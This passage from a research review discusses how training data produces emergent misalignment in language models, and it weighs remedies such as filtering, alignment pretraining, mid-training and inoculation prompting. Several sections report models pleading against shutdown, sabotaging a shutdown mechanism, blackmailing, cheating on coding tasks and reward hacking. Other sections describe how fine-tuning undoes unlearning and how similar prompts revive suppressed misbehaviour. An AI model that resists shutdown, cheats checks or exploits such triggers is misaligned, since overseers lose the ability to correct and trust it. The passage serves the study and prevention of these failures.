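Li and colleagues dispute that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test questions were to the training data, then fine-tuned the model and rated how evil its answers were. The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil rating across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They argue that distance should have mattered much less if the model had taken on such a persona. When they told four of the original models to be evil, without fine-tuning them, the average correlation was only −0.08.

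That average combines a correlation of +0.69 for Gemma 3 with one of −0.66 for OLMo 3.1. OLMo's correlation after fine-tuning is almost the same (−0.65), so for OLMo, distance doesn't distinguish a persona from the effect of training. Li and colleagues also averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions before calculating the correlations, which removes noise and makes individual answers look more predictable than they are.

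Misalignment does seem to be uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that it varies between questions and that the model's activations before fine-tuning can predict some of the variation. The poisoned fish recipes fit the same pattern. A persona could still partly explain the unevenness if the model adopts it more readily in some contexts than others, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

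A model trained on stories about threatened machines might therefore plead against shutdown often when a user threatens to cut its power, less often when a company announces that it will replace the model, and hardly ever when a user closes an account. Reporting how often it pleads in each case would describe what it had learned better than the single label "self-preservation".

### What a misalignment rate measures

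Nearly all these findings depend on another model to judge whether an answer is misaligned. In their position paper, *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers studying humanlike misbehaviour in AI often claim more than their evidence supports. When they scored the same set of answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

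Both of Gemma 3's rates for synthetic text fall within that range, but the difference between them still counts because Vetter and colleagues used one judge and one threshold for both. Their 10.42% isn't comparable with the 7.1% that Dubiński and colleagues found for the educational code, however, because the two studies didn't use the same measure. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and point to a study with the original judging method, in which the judge agreed with each of two people on over 90% of answers. But when most answers are harmless, a judge can agree with people that often and still misclassify many of the harmful ones.

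Gupta and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and one about excrement. Among coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on the first and 4.52% after training on the second. Unusual training data may weaken a model's earlier safety training, whatever its theme. So a study of villains needs a comparison with harmless but equally strange texts, as well as with random pages. The secure code in Betley and colleagues' experiment was a good control for programming, but it didn't control for the effect of unusual data.

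They ask researchers to say which kind of claim they are making. Behavioural evidence shows that a model gives certain answers at a certain rate under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has consistent effects in realistic use. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires intervening and testing other explanations. By this standard, the training experiments are fairly good evidence that particular datasets change behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model learned "malice", "villainy" or "good character", since other descriptions might fit the same data.

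One objection is that waiting for stronger evidence could delay action on a serious risk, as demands for more proof once delayed tobacco regulation. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further tests, as long as nobody presents it as conclusive. Their example of an overstated claim comes from one group's report that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow it, which seemed to show self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task.

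## What does each finding imply for choosing and editing training data?

Some unwanted behaviour can be fixed without changing the training data. If ambiguous instructions cause it, as in the sabotage experiment, the developer should start by writing clearer ones. Where the data is the cause, the right edit depends on whether the model learned a theme or memorised a particular text. Deleting a few stories won't remove a theme found in many others, and adding many stories about contented machines may not stop the model from repeating a line it memorised.

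### Deleting a text that the model recites

Suppose retraining shows that the model recites the lighthouse story. The developer can delete the story and train again, but must first find every copy. Deduplication, a routine step in preparing web data, keeps one copy of each text and drops the rest. If the story appears fifty times, deduplication means the model trains on the line about the ships once in each pass over the data instead of fifty times. The evidence on guessed and recalled passages suggests that a model will seldom memorise a long passage from one copy unless training repeats the data many times.

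Exact matching misses a copy in which the name Marta has been changed to Martha. A looser rule can catch such near-copies, such as one that drops any document sharing more than a certain proportion of its word sequences with a document already kept. The looser the rule, the more often it also drops unrelated documents that share only a licence notice or a famous quotation. Before deleting anything, the developer therefore has to exclude such shared material from the comparison, much as a court filters out unprotected elements in a copyright case.

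Neither rule catches a full paraphrase, so the model can still learn a deleted text's content from one. If a fan site retells the lighthouse story, the model can learn the scene there and may then plead in words that a search for the original line doesn't find. Even Model B, which mostly recited, pleaded slightly more often when trained on paraphrases than when trained without the stories. After deleting a text, the developer should therefore count pleas of every kind as well as appearances of the line.

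Retraining a large model to remove one story is expensive, so developers would like to edit the finished model instead, an approach called unlearning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the existing methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and difficult to evaluate. They tested one of the strongest, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles its activations. It suppressed knowledge related to biological weapons well at first, but soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model had presumably kept the knowledge. The result might be different for a memorised story, but anyone who relies on unlearning should still fine-tune the model on something unrelated and then try the old prompts again.

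### Filtering out a subject

Filtering before training has worked much better, at least for keeping out knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they then ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. In a stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in the last stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

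The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. They also resisted relearning that knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one, so a model trained without shutdown stories could presumably continue one that a user pasted in. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess at multiple-choice questions.

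Dispositions may not respond to filtering in the same way. Two earlier studies removed toxic text from pre-training data, and after safety training the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because they come from a small set of documents, and a model that never reads those documents can't work the facts out. They suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive, and may need to recognise abuse to avoid it.

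A theme is also hard to remove one document at a time. In the earlier example of 10,000 passages that each make a plea very slightly more probable, deleting the 100 highest-ranked passages would make the plea only about 10% less probable. Rosser and Lee failed to filter out most ordinary habits, which fits this arithmetic. Goodfire's filter did reduce harmful compliance, but it removed 30,000 training pairs.

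A broader filter risks removing useful text. Many of the web pages that most strongly activated Vetter and colleagues' misalignment features were opinion posts on politics or morality, and some were the accounts of abuse mentioned earlier. A filter aimed at "evil" would remove these pages along with those about villains, and a model trained on the rest might be worse at recognising coercion when a user describes it.

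### Changing what a model reads about machines

The most direct evidence on themes in pre-training comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a word-list filter removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which cut about 9% of the pre-training documents. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly (third model) or well (fourth model).

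The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 had based 2,671 of the situations on articles and similar material, and the researchers generated the synthetic documents from these. They generated none from the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks. The documents took the form of news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots.

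| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

So adding 1% had a larger effect than removing 9%. The added texts still dealt with the theme, often by showing an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. Filtered data contains almost no examples of such situations.

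The fall from 45% to 9% needs some discounting, because each article question had nearly 3,000 documents of each kind written about situations like it, and a model could do well by remembering how such scenes end. The textbook questions are a better test, and the result there was just as good. But they had the same format, came from the same question-writing model and again offered only two options, so a model could pass by learning to pick whichever option sounds like a responsible AI. That is broader than remembering a scene but much narrower than a disposition to behave responsibly. The documents about badly behaved AIs made a difference only on the article questions. Their effect may have been limited to scenes like the ones they described, or the web may already contain so much text about rogue machines that a little more adds few new effects.

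After post-training, average scores on seven standard tests of general ability also fell, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model given the synthetic documents throughout training had the largest drops, including one from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so they couldn't tell whether such drops were due to chance.

### What survives later training

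These figures describe base models, which are not sold as assistants, so Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the effect persisted. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training data included texts about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The texts could also be added late. Without the instruction, the misalignment rate after post-training was 13.2% when the texts were included throughout training and 15.2% when they were added only in an extra stage at the end, which used about a tenth as many of them.

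OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is less encouraging. Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training in which a developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of documents. The researchers trained two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

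On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the untreated one, and the kind of document mostly didn't matter. The good stories did more to prevent blackmail, while the bad stories led to better results on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models acted as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that test whether they cheat, their averages didn't differ significantly.

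OpenAI suggests that training on text about misaligned AIs makes such failures more salient to a model, so that later training can correct them more easily. This fits an odd result from Tice and colleagues, whose model pretrained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. If this explanation is right, the subject of the documents matters more than their moral, and a developer who credits the moral is explaining the effect at the wrong level of abstraction. Comparing the two studies can't settle whether it is right, because they differ in model size, amount of text and kind of post-training, among other things.

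Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later data can override what a model learned in mid-training. They built on work by Chloe Li and colleagues (2026), who found that documents explaining how an assistant ought to behave can shape what it learns from later, ambiguous examples. In the new study, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who obey a Charter, a set of fairness rules that never mentions price. Another describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Each model trained on one set of documents, then on 8,192 assignments in which both principles lead to the same crew, so it couldn't tell from the examples which principle was right.

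On new assignments where the principles conflicted, the documents determined which one each model followed. The Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheap crew 92% of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to contradict the documents reduced these rates to 13% and 46% respectively, even though the documents contained 190 million tokens.

Models also often failed to follow rules they had only read about. When the later examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the Charter. The figures for a smaller model were 37% and 26%. Most of these results come from one training run each, in a deliberately simple world. But surely more than 2% of the examples in a commercial assistant's post-training data could suggest some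 motive its developers didn't intend.

Baines and colleagues also cite a more encouraging finding by Kutasov and colleagues, that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution can persist through reinforcement learning. Together, the studies suggest that texts about AI conduct help most when post-training demonstrates the same conduct, and that they are a poor substitute for those demonstrations.

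### Giving bad examples an innocent explanation

Sometimes a developer can't remove the bad examples because they also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting keeps them but changes the context in which the model learns from them. In the version described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the developer begins every training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then drops the instruction when the model is deployed.

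Their simplest demonstration used mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

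The explanation that Tan and colleagues favour follows from how training works. Before a model turns its scores for the possible next words into probabilities, each word has a raw score, and training pushes up the score of the right word in proportion to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gave that word. Suppose a model asked in English gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.02. The push is 0.98. With the instruction in place, the probability might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. (The probabilities are invented.) The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training has little reason to change the model's general habits.

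The same method worked on emergent misalignment. When each training example opened with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes in art still learned the narrow task but showed much less broad misalignment. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning matters. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. In some other combinations of traits, though, the instruction overshot or had the opposite of the intended effect.

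Inoculation may tie a trait to a context instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler dataset by opening each example with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, even when a question specified the telltale answer format. But when the prompt included the inoculating instruction, the model called itself Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% of the time for a model that had never been inoculated. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also revived the persona at a substantial rate. If a developer uses "play a machine that fears being switched off" to inoculate a model against pleading, a customer's instruction *not* to play such a machine could later set off the pleading.

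Ordinary phrases can act as triggers, so the obvious alternative is a word with no other use. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a "quarantine" mode. During mid-training, a model with 120 billion weights trained on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it. The model then trained on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with an instruction that put it in quarantine. Outside quarantine, it gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but not the documents. On a range of other tests, misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over outside quarantine.

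It did no better than the plain instruction, which reduced risky advice further and other misalignment about as much. Prompts that resembled the training instructions brought some of the misbehaviour back even without the special token. The benefit also didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion weights.

### Trying a remedy before relying on it

When nobody knows whether a model is reciting particular texts or generalising from themes, the trial with originals, paraphrases and controls should come before a full edit of the training data, because the trial takes less work.

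The trial's results may not hold for a larger model. Baines and colleagues also ran their mid-training on a model with four billion weights, and no amount of it changed the model's behaviour. A developer who had tested only that model would have dismissed a method that works, under some conditions, on larger ones. The quarantine token worked well at 120 billion weights but unreliably at 550 billion, so a developer who had tested it only at the smaller size could have trusted it too much. Small-scale retraining is good for comparing datasets, which is how Kowal and colleagues used it, but the full-sized model may not respond by the same amount.

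After the edit, the developer should vary the prompts in several ways. Rewording and translating the shutdown notices tests whether the remedy depends on particular strings, as long as the developer also rewords prompts for an unrelated behaviour as a control. Changing the setting, for example to an agent whose current task will end with its own deletion, tests whether the remedy still works when the plot is the same.

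The most important test prompts are those that resemble the data behind the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the same questions came with an instruction to put the answer in a Python string. Diluting the bad data had made misalignment rare on ordinary questions but left much of the problem in place. For the shutdown stories, the equivalent test would be to announce the shutdown in a conversation about ships or in the style of a short story.

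*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured how strongly different prompts revived a suppressed behaviour. Prompts that revived it strongly brought the model's activations, just before it answered, close to their state under the inoculating instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's strength better than any comparison of the texts, so guessing which prompts resemble the training data may not be enough. A developer could rank thousands of ordinary customer instructions by activation similarity and test the closest.

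Rare failures also take many trials to see. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 harmless conversations followed the training on insecure code, and the misalignment rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%. To have a 95% chance of meeting even one such answer, a tester would need

ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0041) ≈ 730

answers. Someone who read 100 would probably report that the problem had gone.

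| Finding | What to remove | What to add | How to check | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model recites a text | Every copy and near-copy | Nothing | Try to extract the text, and count reworded versions | A paraphrase survives |
| The model knows dangerous facts | Documents on the subject | Nothing | Question it after fine-tuning, and with a source in the prompt | Useful knowledge goes too |
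| The behaviour follows a theme | Little, or a whole subject | Varied texts in which agents in the same position act well, and demonstrations in post-training | Test new settings after all later training | Later examples override the texts |
| Bad examples also teach something useful | The bad examples, if anyone can separate them | An instruction that accounts for the bad part | Use prompts that resemble the training data | Similar wording revives the behaviour |
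| Mixed or unknown | Nothing yet | Paraphrases and matched controls, in a trial | Compare rates after retraining | The trial model is unlike the real one |

### Learning the phrases of good conduct

A model can also copy the good examples that developers add to its training data. If it is trained on a few thousand polite acceptances of shutdown, it may learn to write "I understand, and I support your decision" whenever someone mentions an off switch. The measured rate of pleading would then fall to zero, but the developer would learn very little from that about what the model does when it can quietly postpone the shutdown.

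Baines and colleagues found something close to this in the Charter model that switched to cheap crews after 164 contrary examples. It still knew the Charter and, when asked, still claimed to care about its rules. In conversation it was hard to tell apart from the model that obeyed them. Another model, which they trained using reinforcement learning with written reasoning, sometimes quoted the Charter word for word from its mid-training documents and then picked the cheap crew anyway. In an extraction test, such quoting would count as evidence that the model had learned the Charter very well.

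Their experiment with prices suggests a better measure than asking the model. They raised the price of the crew that the Charter required. Models whose training examples had never contradicted the Charter kept choosing that crew as the price rose, while the one trained with 2% contrary examples stopped choosing it. A developer could test compliance with shutdown in a similar way, by increasing how much shutting down would set back the task, from an unsent email to a week's unsaved work, and noting when the model stops complying.

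Better examples can help, such as Kutasov and colleagues' conversations in which the assistant also discusses its reasons. Reasons can become stock phrases too, so the examples need to vary in setting and wording, and the developer should keep some kinds of situation out of training. Reinforcement learning gives the model no fixed wording to imitate, because it rewards answers that the model writes itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training scenarios and under adversarial pressure. But the reward still comes from a grader, and if the grader gives higher scores to answers that include "I support your decision", the model will learn to write it.
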